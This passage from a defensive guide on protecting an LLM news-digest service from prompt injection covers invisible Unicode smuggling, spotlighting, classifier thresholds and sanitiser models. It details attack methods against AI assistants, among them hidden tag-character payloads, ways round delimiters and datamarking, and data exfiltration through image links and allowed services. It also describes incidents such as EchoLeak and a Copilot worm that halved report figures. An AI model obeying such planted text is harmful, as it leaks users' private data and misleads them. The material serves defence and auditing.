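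Graves's results changed a great deal when the models could run Python. Claude Haiku 4.5's average rate rose from 0.8% to 49.2%, because a model that can't read invisible text directly can write a few lines of code to decode it. These averages include runs in which the system prompt pointed out the hidden characters or explained the code. Someone who controls only an article can't add those hints, and without them the rates with tools were between 0 and 11%.

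Graves also tested a second code, which writes each letter as eight invisible characters, using the zero-width space for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner for 1. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of these messages and almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed every message in tag characters and 48 to 68% of the zero-width ones. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* explains that variation selectors can also carry any data. Tag characters are the most urgent to remove for a summariser without tools, but removing only those will no longer be enough once the developer adds a tool.

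### Decode, normalise, remove, repeat

The filter must run after the text has been decoded. A JSON file can represent the invisible A as `\uDB40\uDC41`, which is twelve ordinary characters until a parser converts them, and HTML has a similar notation. A filter that searches the raw file for tag characters will miss both. The digest service should therefore clean the fields that `extractArticle` returns, not the page that line 4 fetches.

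The next step is normalisation, which replaces different ways of writing the same character with one. Developers often choose NFKC, which also replaces compatibility characters, such as the wide Latin letters in Japanese text, with their ordinary equivalents. It leaves tag characters unchanged because Unicode defines no equivalents for them, as trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out. It doesn't remove zero-width characters or variation selectors either. NFKC is also risky for news because it turns 10² into 102. The milder NFC, which mainly combines letters with their accents, is enough here.

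The program can then remove the chosen characters or reject the text. One reason to reject it is that tag characters are rare in ordinary mail, and Microsoft (2026) treats them as a strong warning sign. However, tag characters don't identify the kind of attack. According to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*, about 96% of what Microsoft flagged in its search for smuggled instructions came from a phishing campaign. The sender had put a tag character inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise them, and the sampled messages contained no instructions to an AI. Microsoft advises removing invisible characters before a filter looks for suspicious words.

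The digest service should remove invisible Unicode characters and log the removal. If it instead rejected articles containing them, anyone with a reader account could keep a story out of the digest by pasting one invisible character into a comment that the extractor fails to filter out.

A single removal pass can fail in languages that store text in 16-bit units, such as Java and JavaScript. A tag character is too large for one unit, so it is stored as a surrogate pair, a high unit followed by a low one. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the example of the sequence high, high, low, low. The middle two units form a tag character, and the outer two are unpaired. When the filter deletes the middle pair, the outer two become adjacent and form a new tag character at a point the filter has already passed.

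AWS's solution is to delete stray halves as well and repeat until nothing changes. However, its Java function checks only the last 16 bits of each code point for strays, so it mistakenly deletes some rare Chinese characters too, from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF.

### A rule for the digest service

Simply deleting every invisible character damages legitimate text. The emoji for the flag of England is a black flag followed by tag characters for the letters "gbeng" and a closing tag, so only the black flag remains when the tags are deleted. A family emoji splits into separate people without its zero-width joiners. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside everyday words, and several Indian scripts need both the joiner and the non-joiner. Hebrew and Arabic use invisible direction marks to keep punctuation in place beside Latin text.

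The developer can handle most of this with a short function:

```
function clean(text) {
  let before;
  do {
    before = text;
    text = removeHidden(text.toWellFormed()).normalize("NFC");
  } while (text !== before);
  return text;
}
```

`toWellFormed` replaces each stray half with a visible replacement mark, so two strays can't meet later. The loop also catches cases where a deletion brings a letter and its accent together. `removeHidden` applies these rules:

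- Delete tag characters, except in the exact sequences for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales.
- Delete variation selectors, except a single U+FE0E or U+FE0F directly after an emoji.
- Keep one joiner or non-joiner directly after a letter of a script that uses it, and one joiner inside an emoji sequence. Delete the rest.
- Keep single direction marks in articles in Hebrew or Arabic script. Delete them elsewhere.
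- Delete zero-width spaces and any other character that Unicode lists as invisible by default.

The Persian word in the table is *mi-khāham*, "I want", with a non-joiner where the hyphen stands. The results follow from the rules.

| Text | Deleting everything invisible | The proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Flag of England | Black flag | Flag of England |
| Black flag followed by a hidden "Hi!" | Black flag | Black flag |
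| *mi-khāham* | The two parts run together, a non-standard spelling | Unchanged |
| English question with a message in zero-width binary | Question only | Question only |

The rules still damage some text. Certain Japanese names need a variation selector to show the right form of a character, and Thai uses zero-width spaces to mark where a line may break, so a digest in those languages would need further exceptions. An attacker could also hide a little data in Persian text by adding or omitting non-joiners, but many of these changes would visibly alter the shapes of the letters.

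The developer should apply `clean` to the four page fields before line 6 joins them, and to the feed's title. The developer should also apply it to the model's reply on line 15, because a model can write tag characters as well as read them.

An auditor can test this filter far more thoroughly than any filter for persuasive sentences, which nobody can list in full. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, and a script can put each one between two English letters, run `clean` on the result and list any invisible character that remains. Context matters only for the few exceptions and the stray halves, which the auditor can test separately. When a new version of Unicode adds characters, the auditor runs the script again.

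Removing invisible characters comes close to a complete fix for invisible text because there are finitely many of them and the Unicode Consortium publishes the list. A commenter on a newspaper's site can still type the same request in ordinary letters, but the newspaper's moderators can then see it.

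## Microsoft 365 Copilot: marking outside text and screening it

A character filter doesn't remove a request typed in ordinary letters. The developer can instead mark the request as part of the article, or screen the article and reject it entirely. Microsoft researchers published a marking method called spotlighting in 2024, and by early 2025 the company was also running a screening classifier in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. The security company Aim Security then found that a single email could pass that classifier and make Copilot leak private files.

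### One sentence marked three ways

In spotlighting, the program changes the outside text in some regular way, then uses the system prompt to describe the change and tell the model never to obey text in that form. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions, shown here on a sentence from the bridge story.

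| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No marking | `The council has closed the bridge.` |
| Delimiters | `<<The council has closed the bridge.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^council^has^closed^the^bridge.` |
| Encoding (base64) | `VGhlIGNvdW5jaWwgaGFzIGNsb3NlZCB0aGUgYnJpZGdlLg==` |

Delimiters mark only the two ends of the text, so a payload in the middle of a long article may be thousands of words from the nearest one. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, so any planted phrase of two or more words contains at least one. Encoding rewrites the whole text in base64, which represents data using 64 ordinary characters. Capable models can read base64 without a decoding tool and are unlikely to treat it as something the developer wrote.

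### The test on 1,000 documents

Hines and colleagues, all at Microsoft, generated 1,000 documents with planted instructions. Each instruction was a variation on a request to forget the earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. They gave the documents to three OpenAI models, the newest being the June 2023 version of GPT-4. An attack counted as successful only if the model replied with the keyword instead of a summary.

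The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on summarising were as follows.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 50 to 60%, depending on the experiment |
| A warning in the system prompt | Almost unchanged |
| Warning and delimiters | About half the original rate |
| Warning and datamarking | 3.1% |
| Warning and encoding | 0.0% |

When the task was to answer questions about a document, datamarking left a rate of 8.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% on GPT-4.

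These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are three years old, and newer ones may respond better to a plain warning. The Hacker News describes an August 2026 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL tested instructions that copy themselves from one AI agent to another. A one-paragraph warning in the system prompt almost stopped the payloads they tried from spreading.

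The 2024 test was also easy in one respect, because every payload tried to take over the entire reply. An attacker targeting the digest service would probably prefer to add one false sentence to a normal summary, which would have been a failed attack under the strict count. Hines and colleagues report the same trends under a looser count that included any sign of influence. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the marking, whom a later section covers.

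Adding a few examples of attacks being ignored to the system prompt cut the attack success rate below 5%. The researchers were wary of this result because the examples closely resembled the test payloads, so the model may have learned to recognise little beyond this particular attack.

### What marking does to the summary

Datamarking did not measurably reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four standard language tests, which covered questions about a passage, the tone of film reviews and the meaning of words in context. With base64 encoding, GPT-4 did well on most of the tests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse. The researchers also noticed that decoding sometimes led to mistakes or invented content, and they recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

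This makes the 0.0% in the table less impressive. It was measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had trouble reading base64, so some attacks may have failed simply because the model misread the payload along with the rest of the article. An auditor who tests encoding on the digest service should measure attack success and summary quality on the same model, and check names and figures in the summaries against the original article.

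### Why it works, and how it fails

Hines and colleagues thought of the marks as a signal of where text comes from, but they admit they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. Google's researchers concluded instead that this version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, so the model was less likely to read them as instructions. Summaries kept most of their quality, but the researchers expected the defence to do poorly against attacks in some languages.

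If marks work by identifying a text's author to the model, they should help against any instruction in the text. But if they mostly work by breaking up familiar trigger phrases, they will help less against a payload that has none, such as the note about page layout that sent Comet to a user's inbox. Neither team's evidence shows which explanation holds for current models, so the auditor should include some payloads written as ordinary advice.

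An attacker who knows the method can also try to get around it:

- With delimiters, the attacker writes the closing delimiter into the article, so that the payload appears to come after it. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters for this reason.
- With datamarking at spaces, the attacker writes a payload that has no spaces.
- With a simple cipher such as ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, the attacker encodes the payload in advance. The program's own encoding then turns it back into plain English.

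Base64 is much harder to exploit in the last way. For datamarking, the researchers suggest placing markers at random points between tokens and choosing a new marker for each request. If the marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*<sup>*k*</sup> chance of guessing it. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possibilities. Even if the attacker can't guess the marker, the model may still follow instructions in the marked text.

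The researchers also suggest U+E000, a character that Unicode reserves for private use, as a simple marker. A commenter could also type it, and the `clean` function from the previous section would keep it because Unicode doesn't list it as invisible. The digest service should delete it from the article before adding its own markers.

Marking must also cover every route by which outside text reaches the model. In July 2026 Manifold Security described a flaw in the software that connects AI agents to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft had given some of its tools a safeguard against prompt injection, but the tool that returned descriptions of proposed code changes didn't have it. An invisible comment in such a description could redirect a reviewer's agent into projects that the attacker had no right to see. Testing the protected functions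 wouldn't reveal this kind of gap, but an auditor can find it by listing all the functions that return outside text and checking each one.

### A score and a threshold

A screening classifier gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, for how much it resembles an attack. The developer picks a threshold and rejects everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean articles, so a detector's performance can be judged only at a given threshold.

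Suppose that one article in 10,000 contains a payload, and that at the chosen threshold the classifier catches 95% of poisoned articles and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Both rates look good. Among 10,000 articles, the classifier will on average catch 0.95 poisoned ones and reject about 100 of the 9,999 clean ones. In general, if *p* is the share of poisoned articles, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

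clean articles rejected per poisoned article caught = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*dp*)

which here comes to about 105. Fewer than 1% of the rejected articles contain an attack.

Even at 100% detection, there would still be 100 false alarms for every attack caught, because the false alarm rate applies to clean articles, and almost all of the articles are clean. For half of the rejections to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one clean article in 10,500. To show that it meets this rate, by the 3/*n* rule for clean runs, the tester would need to run some 30,000 clean articles without a single false alarm.

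Whether 105 false alarms for each poisoned story caught is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the digest service reads 100 articles a day, it will lose about one clean story a day and catch a poisoned one every three or four months. That is acceptable if a poisoned story could put a fraudulent link in every subscriber's inbox, but not if the worst outcome is a summary in rhyme. The service can also make false alarms less harmful by printing a rejected story's headline and link without a summary, so that the model never reads the article but subscribers still hear about the story.

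If a company's staff receive 100,000 legitimate emails a day, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate hides 1,000 of them from the office assistant. An employee who asks for everything a client has written about a contract may then get an answer that leaves out an email without any sign of the omission. The company that runs the assistant therefore has a strong reason to set a high threshold for flagging messages, which lets more attacks through.

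Real detectors can have false alarm rates well above 1%. Chen and colleagues' small text detector would reject about 740 of 10,000 clean articles at the rate they measured on Markdown pages. Its false alarm rate on HTML was less than a fifth of that, so a developer who relied on the HTML figure and fed the detector the output of `extractArticle` could get several times as many false alarms as expected. The comparison was also not entirely independent, because Chen and colleagues built the detector.

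The arithmetic also holds only if attacks arrive at random. An attacker who can test payloads against the classifier, or a similar one, will send only those that pass, so a 95% detection rate measured on a fixed collection is little help in estimating that attacker's chances.

### The article about prompt injection

If one of today's stories is about prompt injection and quotes three typical payloads in full, a classifier may flag it as an attack. A journalist wrote the story to inform readers, but it contains the phrases the classifier was trained to associate with attacks. Google's search of Common Crawl had the same problem.

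False alarms therefore cluster by topic. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of all news could flag nearly every article on computer security, and a digest for security staff would lose the stories its readers want most. Because an overall average would hide this problem, a developer should measure the false alarm rate on the service's own feeds and include a few dozen articles about prompt injection in the test set.

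It is also unclear whether a classifier should reject such an article. A quoted payload is still part of the prompt, and a model might follow it even though nobody planted it as an attack. Rejecting the article would wrongly treat the journalist as an attacker, but the text may still be dangerous. Deleting only the quoted payloads, which the next section discusses, would remove the examples the article is about.

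Marking suits an article that quotes attacks better than screening does, because a model that recognises the marks can describe the payloads without following them. The auditor can test this by asking the model to summarise a saved article that contains several harmless payloads. The summary should mention that the article quotes attacks, and the model should not follow any of them.

### How EchoLeak got private files out of Copilot

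Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails and documents for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An email from a stranger can therefore end up in the same prompt as a confidential file. Aim Security's researchers used this in EchoLeak, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Security's account.

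The attacker sends an email to an employee, who doesn't have to open it. The email passes Microsoft's classifier because its instructions are worded like an ordinary business request to the recipient. Later, the employee asks Copilot about a project. Copilot retrieves the email along with the internal documents, and the planted text leads it to put the most sensitive details available to it into a web address in its answer. The email also contains an instruction not to mention it, so the employee gets no hint of where the address came from.

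A link leaks data only when someone clicks it, so Aim Security had Copilot present the address as an image, which a browser loads automatically. The attacker can then read the data in their server's log of requested addresses, though the employee might notice a broken picture.

| What happened | What should have prevented it | Where the failure was |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot accepted an email containing instructions | The classifier, which didn't recognise them | Input |
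| The email and internal files went into one prompt | A separation between outside and internal text, which Copilot lacked | Input |
| The answer contained an outside link with private data in it | A filter for outside links, which missed one of the two ways to write a link in Markdown | Output |
| The browser loaded the image from an outside server | A content security policy, the list of sites from which a page may load things. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it | Output |

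The two kinds of failure need different repairs. Microsoft can retrain the classifier, but there will always be another polite business request that wasn't in its training data. The failures on the output side were ordinary programming mistakes. A proper Markdown parser can find every link in an answer, and a tester can confirm the fix with one example of each notation. That repair alone would have stopped both the link and the image. Removing the Teams service from the list would have stopped only the image, and the employee could still have clicked on a link.

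Microsoft had already fixed a similar Copilot flaw in July 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes that flaw, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email led the assistant to gather data from the inbox and put it into a link for the user to click. EchoLeak also used an email to make Copilot put data into a link, but it did not require a click.

Reddy and Gujral argue that a strict separation between trusted and untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak. They suggest, for example, wrapping outside emails in tags and telling the model not to obey anything between them. But this is the delimiter version of spotlighting, which only halved the attacks' success rate in Microsoft's test and which Hines and colleagues advise against. Reddy and Gujral also propose access rules based on where a text came from, which are a stronger defence. If Copilot left strangers' emails out of any answer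 that draws on confidential files, those emails couldn't influence the answer, however they were worded. However, an answer that drew on a project's confidential files could then no longer include what an outside supplier wrote about the project.

Reddy and Gujral's list of Copilot's defences includes a classifier, an output filter and a content security policy, but no marking. EchoLeak is therefore evidence about screening and output checks, but not about how well datamarking would have worked.

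A few months later, researchers showed that an attacker may not need a browser to load anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares their attack, ShadowLeak, with EchoLeak. An email with visually hidden instructions targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research tool while it was connected to Gmail. The tool looked for sensitive messages and then visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers. A content security policy in the user's browser has no effect on such a request, and the user's employer might not see it in its own logs, so the assistant's provider has to restrict which addresses its servers will visit.

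### The rating and the fix

Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had made initial repairs by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June, when Fortune (2025) called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers that had used the flaw.

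The attack doesn't require the employee to open the email or follow a link, but the employee does have to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. This requirement offers little protection to anyone who uses Copilot every day.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. The US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that, according to both entries, an attacker can reach the flaw over a network without an account or any action by the user. Two careful ratings of the same flaw differed by almost two points, which is a reason to read the description in an audit report before the score.

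Reddy and Gujral also describe changes Microsoft made to remove images and some kinds of link from outside emails before Copilot reads them. This sanitising makes an attack less convenient, but an attacker could describe an address in words and have the model assemble it. The check on Copilot's finished answer is therefore still necessary.

The digest service has a similar image problem. It sends its summaries as HTML, and if line 19 doesn't escape them, a summary could contain an image that subscribers' mail programs load automatically. The prompt contains no private files to steal, but the attacker would learn who had opened the email and when. The fix proposed in the audit also covers this.

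### The Copilot flaws of summer 2026

Security researchers disclosed several more Copilot flaws in the summer of 2026. "Copilot" is the name of several products, and not all of these flaws were in the product that EchoLeak affected.

| Flaw | Product | How the instruction got in | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak (June) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A link the user clicked | Emails and files, sent out in an image address |
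| Copilot for Word (28 July) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hidden text in an attached document | False figures in a new document |
| ChatMate (August) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hidden text in an uploaded document | Remote control of the user's Copilot session |
| CoSnitch, data theft (August) | Copilot Personal | A link the user clicked | Data from connected apps, sent out when Copilot fetched an address |
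| CoSnitch, memory (August) | Copilot Personal | Hidden text on a web page | Lasting instructions in Copilot's memory |

CoSnitch had the most mixed causes. The security company Varonis reported it to Microsoft in December 2025, and patches followed on 18 August 2026. In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the data theft starts with a link that opens Copilot and runs a prompt written by the attacker. Because the prompt arrives as the user's own message, a classifier for emails and web pages would never examine it, and the program wouldn't mark it as outside text. The fix is to stop links from running prompts without the user's consent.

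The memory flaw in CoSnitch does share EchoLeak's cause on the input side. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, hidden text on the page made Copilot save an instruction in its permanent memory. The summary looked normal, but the instruction remained in every later conversation until the user found and deleted it, even after a password change. A rule that Copilot must ask the user before saving anything from a web page to memory would have caught this, but a filter on outgoing links would not, because no private data left during this step. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch.

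SearchLeak, which Varonis also found, is closer to EchoLeak in how the data got out. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the attack put the stolen text in an image address, which Bing's image search fetched for the attacker. The content security policy allowed Bing, as it had allowed Teams a year earlier. A retest of EchoLeak with the original Teams address would have passed, but Microsoft could have found the Bing route by checking whether each service the policy allowed could fetch an arbitrary address.

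Like EchoLeak, ChatMate began with outside text that Copilot obeyed, but it also depended on a separate flaw. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) describes how researchers at the data security company Rubrik hid white text in a Word document. The text caused Copilot to run the attacker's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The code then escaped through a flaw in the underlying cloud software. Callahan identifies this flaw as a conventional mistake in how Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service handled file paths, with a severity of 8.8. Spotlighting can't fix such a mistake, though a model that had ignored the white text would never have run the code. Reports disagree on the date of the fix. Rubrik's head of research put it in mid-March, according to *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Villamil, 2026), while Callahan dates the patch to June.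 They may be describing separate repairs to Copilot and to the cloud software.

The flaw in Copilot for Word is the best test of how much Microsoft's input defences had improved since EchoLeak. Håkon Måløy, who discovered it, hid instructions in a document in small white text. Antipov (2026) explains in *Минус половина бюджета за клик. Встречайте новый метод автоматического взома через Copilot* that Copilot removed the formatting before the model read the document, so the hidden text looked like the rest. When a user drafted a report from the document, Copilot halved all the financial figures. It also copied the instructions into the new report, again in white, so they could affect any report a colleague based on it. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, calls this a full self-replicating worm. It spreads more slowly than that name suggests, because someone has to use each infected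 document in Copilot before it can infect another.

Måløy reported the flaw on 6 March and published it 144 days later, on 28 July. In between, according to The Hacker News, Microsoft blocked the wording in his report and moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy changed the instructions, and the whole attack worked again on GPT-5.6 the next day. It still worked when he published.

Blocking one wording is the weakest form of screening, and a new model might not fix the problem. Two fixed rules would have done more here. Before removing the formatting, Copilot could discard text that a reader can't see. It could also block white text on a white page in its output. The second rule wouldn't protect the figures, but the copied instructions would appear in black at the end of the report, where a colleague might read them.

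## Models that cut instructions out of an article

If a classifier blocks the bridge story because of one planted sentence, subscribers lose the whole article. Deleting that sentence and summarising the rest would be better. Several research groups have therefore built sanitiser models, which are language models or other learned systems that delete suspected instructions from a text before the text reaches the main model.

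### A second model that returns a clean copy

In the simplest version, after line 7 of the listing, the digest service sends the article to a second model, asks it to return the same text without any instructions to AI systems, and builds the prompt from the reply.

The second model has the same weakness as the first, so it may follow the planted sentence instead of deleting it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a related defence, in which a model paraphrases outside text before the main model reads it. In 82.7% of cases, the paraphrasing model carried out the planted task itself. The main model never received the instruction, which can make the defence look successful in a test. In the digest service, the second model might return the bridge story in rhyme, or only the attacker's sentence, and the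 summariser would treat the result as the article.

A model told to look for instructions can still miss them. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o detect and delete payloads, using their own version of PromptArmor, a published tool. On a set of news articles, this reduced the attack success rate only from 91% to 75%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

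The second model can also damage an article that contains no payload, for instance by changing a figure as it copies the text. The developer can prevent it from adding or altering words by numbering the sentences, asking the model only for the numbers of those to delete, and having ordinary code delete them. A payload could still make the model choose the wrong sentences, or none.

### PISanitizer

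Geng and colleagues designed their tool, PISanitizer, to exploit the fact that models follow planted instructions. It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs all the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads that assign their own weights. When a model is about to follow an instruction, its tokens tend to get high weights.

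PISanitizer works as follows:

1. It gives the article to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with an instruction to do anything the text tells it to do. The model produces one token and stops.
2. For each token *k* in the article, the program reads the attention weights from the new token. It averages them over the *H* heads of each layer and keeps the highest layer average: *s<sub>k</sub>* = max<sub>*l*</sub> (1/*H*) Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *a<sub>k</sub><sup>lh</sup>*.
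3. It smooths these scores along the text, finds the peaks, and joins peaks that are less than 10 tokens apart into groups.
4. It deletes the group with the highest score, if that score is above 0.01.
5. It repeats the process until there is nothing left to delete, up to five times.

In the bridge story, the request for rhyme is the only thing the model can obey, so its tokens should stand out. The instruction in step 1 is deliberately unrelated to the real task. When the researchers used the real task instead, the model also attended to the facts it needed for its answer, and the program deleted some of them. On clean texts, the question-answering score fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

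This creates a dilemma for the attacker, because a payload that is better at making models obey should also be easier to find.

The researchers tested the tool on 100 examples from each of six sets of long documents. In the set closest to the digest service's task, a model summarises several news stories together. The payload was meant to replace the summary with an apology that the text was too long. Llama 3.1 8B cleaned the text in every case, and the table shows the results for each model that wrote the summaries.

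| Model writing the summary | Attack success without PISanitizer | With PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 0% |

An attack that never succeeds in 100 runs could still have a true success rate as high as 3%. The OpenAI models had little room to improve on this task, but PISanitizer helped them more elsewhere. When GPT-5 had to complete a piece of code, the same type of attack succeeded 68% of the time without PISanitizer and never with it.

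The researchers also tested payloads that kept the main task and added a request, such as asking for the name of a river. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the news summaries, these payloads succeeded 60% of the time without the tool and never with it.

PISanitizer deleted only 0.81 tokens on average from clean documents, and the score for news summaries, which measures overlap with a reference summary, stayed at 0.28. In documents with a payload, it found about 90% of the planted tokens, and about 80% of the tokens it deleted were planted.

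Cleaning a text of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds on an H100, an expensive data-centre graphics card, so the digest service would need about three minutes for 100 articles. It would also have to run the small model itself, because companies that rent out models don't normally expose attention weights.

Geng and colleagues then designed six adaptive attacks. In one, they repeated the payload three times. In another, they used the payload to tell the model to do nothing if it had received the cleaning instruction. They also used an optimiser to search for a string of tokens that would lower the payload's attention scores. None of the six attacks succeeded more than 4% of the time.

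The optimised attacks were not very strong, however. They succeeded only 62% of the time even without PISanitizer, compared with 96% for an optimised attack that ignored it. The researchers say that making a payload both effective and inconspicuous pulled the optimiser in different directions. That may be the dilemma at work, or the optimiser may simply have been too weak. They also didn't test encoded payloads, which a large model might decode and obey while the small cleaning model found nothing to follow. (The next section covers attacks on other defences by independent researchers.)

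### SONAR on the bridge story

Datta and colleagues' tool, SONAR, uses a classifier instead of generating text. The classifier performs natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. It has 184 million parameters and returns only three probabilities, so it can misjudge a payload but can't carry out its instructions.

SONAR splits the article into sentences and compares each sentence *S<sub>i</sub>* with the developer's instruction *I*. If *p<sub>e</sub>* is the probability that the first text supports the second and *p<sub>c</sub>* the probability that it contradicts it, the two main scores are

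*a<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>e</sub>*(*I*, *S<sub>i</sub>*) − *p<sub>c</sub>*(*I*, *S<sub>i</sub>*)

*c<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>c</sub>*(*S<sub>i</sub>*, *I*)

An ordinary fact neither supports nor contradicts a request for a summary, so both scores should be close to zero. A command that conflicts with the request should have a low *a* and a high *c*. SONAR expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from the article's average (a z-score) and adds them up:

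*q<sub>i</sub>* = z(*c<sub>i</sub>*) + z(−*a<sub>i</sub>*)

Here is a short version of the bridge story with one planted sentence. The *a* and *c* scores are invented, and the *q* values follow from the formula.

| Sentence | *a* | *c* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council has closed the bridge. | 0.00 | 0.02 | −1.02 |
| Engineers found cracks in two supports. | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.85 |
| Repairs will take six weeks. | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.83 |
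| (A request that any software summarising the page write in rhyme) | −0.60 | 0.70 | 4.47 |
| Buses will use the ring road. | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.89 |
| Nearby shops will stay open. | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.88 |

SONAR first picks out the most suspicious sentences, called seeds. A sentence becomes a seed if its *q* is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is 3.00 here, so the planted sentence qualifies. A sentence also becomes a seed if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.5 or more of being an instruction or command.

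SONAR then expands the seed, because a payload may span several sentences. It adds a neighbouring sentence if that sentence's *a* is at least half a standard deviation below the average. The cut-off here is −0.23, and both neighbours are well above it.

Next, it compares each sentence with the ones beside it. A sentence such as "Here is the new version" doesn't contradict the task, but SONAR can remove it if links scoring at least 0.05 connect it to a seed, directly or through one sentence in between. If every link in this story scores lower, SONAR deletes only the planted sentence and returns the other five in their original order.

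The same rules can damage the article when there is no payload. Without the planted sentence, the other scores are so similar that none counts as an outlier. SONAR then makes the sentence with the highest *q* a seed anyway, in case there is a subtle attack. That is now the sentence about the cracks. The cut-off for absorbing neighbours has risen to −0.03, so SONAR also deletes the sentence about the six weeks of repairs. The article loses two of its five facts because of score differences of a few hundredths. Some sentence is always at risk, although other scores would give other results and a longer article would lose a smaller share.

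### How SONAR performed

In their main test, Datta and colleagues gave five models 208 short tasks with outside text, using payloads meant to make the model output the word "Hacked!". Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 33% and 98% of the time, depending on the model and the wording. With SONAR, none succeeded more than 2.4% of the time.

Another test used BIPIA, a benchmark where the payload can be anywhere in the text. SONAR cut the attack success rate from 32.5% to 2% on emails and from 32% to zero on a task labelled "abstract". It did worse on computer code, which doesn't consist of sentences, and 15% of attacks still succeeded there.

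On clean text, the task-completion score fell by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model. This drop probably understates the damage to a news digest, because the score measures whether the reply addresses the task, and the researchers deliberately excluded factual correctness from it. A summary of the bridge story that left out the length of the repairs could still get full marks.

On a high-end consumer graphics card, SONAR took an average of 0.04 seconds on clean texts and 0.33 seconds on the slowest type of attack. But the clean texts averaged only 2.2 sentences, and the amount of computation grows with the number of sentences.

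The short texts also make the results harder to interpret. In a text of *n* sentences, no value can be more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the average. For three sentences this limit is 1.41, so the 1.5 rule can never select a seed. The simplest attack produced texts averaging 3.2 sentences, so the check for commands, or the rule that always picks a seed, must have caught many of those payloads. Changing SONAR's thresholds made no difference to the results. Datta and colleagues take that as a sign of robustness, but the thresholds may seldom have mattered in texts this short.

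The researchers' adaptive attacks did little better than the originals. Repeating the payload raised the success rate to at most 2.4%. Adding optimised tokens that made the payload look less contradictory gave at most 1.9%. The optimiser targeted only *c*, though, and a more determined attacker would also target *a* and the check for commands. In the last attack, the researchers broke up the payload and mixed the pieces with sentences that agreed with the task. This attack almost never succeeded, but the score for the legitimate task fell to between 0.67 and 0.69, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 under the ordinary attacks.

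### Recipes, appeals and other legitimate commands

On Saturdays the newspaper prints a recipe, and the digest service summarises it with the news. SONAR's check for commands would probably treat it like this:

| Sentence | Command? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| This soup serves four. | No | Kept |
| Melt the butter in a large pan. | Yes | Deleted |
| Add the leeks and cook for ten minutes. | Yes | Deleted |
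| By then the leeks are soft. | No | Deleted |
| Add the potatoes and stock, and simmer for 20 minutes. | Yes | Deleted |
| The soup keeps for three days. | No | Kept |

The published pseudocode deletes everything between the first seed and the last, so the sentence about the soft leeks disappears. The paper's prose could also mean deleting a separate stretch around each seed, which would remove less. At best, the summariser receives only the information that the soup serves four and keeps for three days. Its summary may note that the method is missing or include an invented one. If every sentence is a command, SONAR keeps only the least suspicious, so a 12-step recipe could shrink to one step.

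PISanitizer's mistakes could be more dangerous because it removes at most five groups of tokens. An article on replacing a light fitting might lose the instruction to turn off the power but keep the steps that follow, and a reader of the summary would not know that a step was missing.

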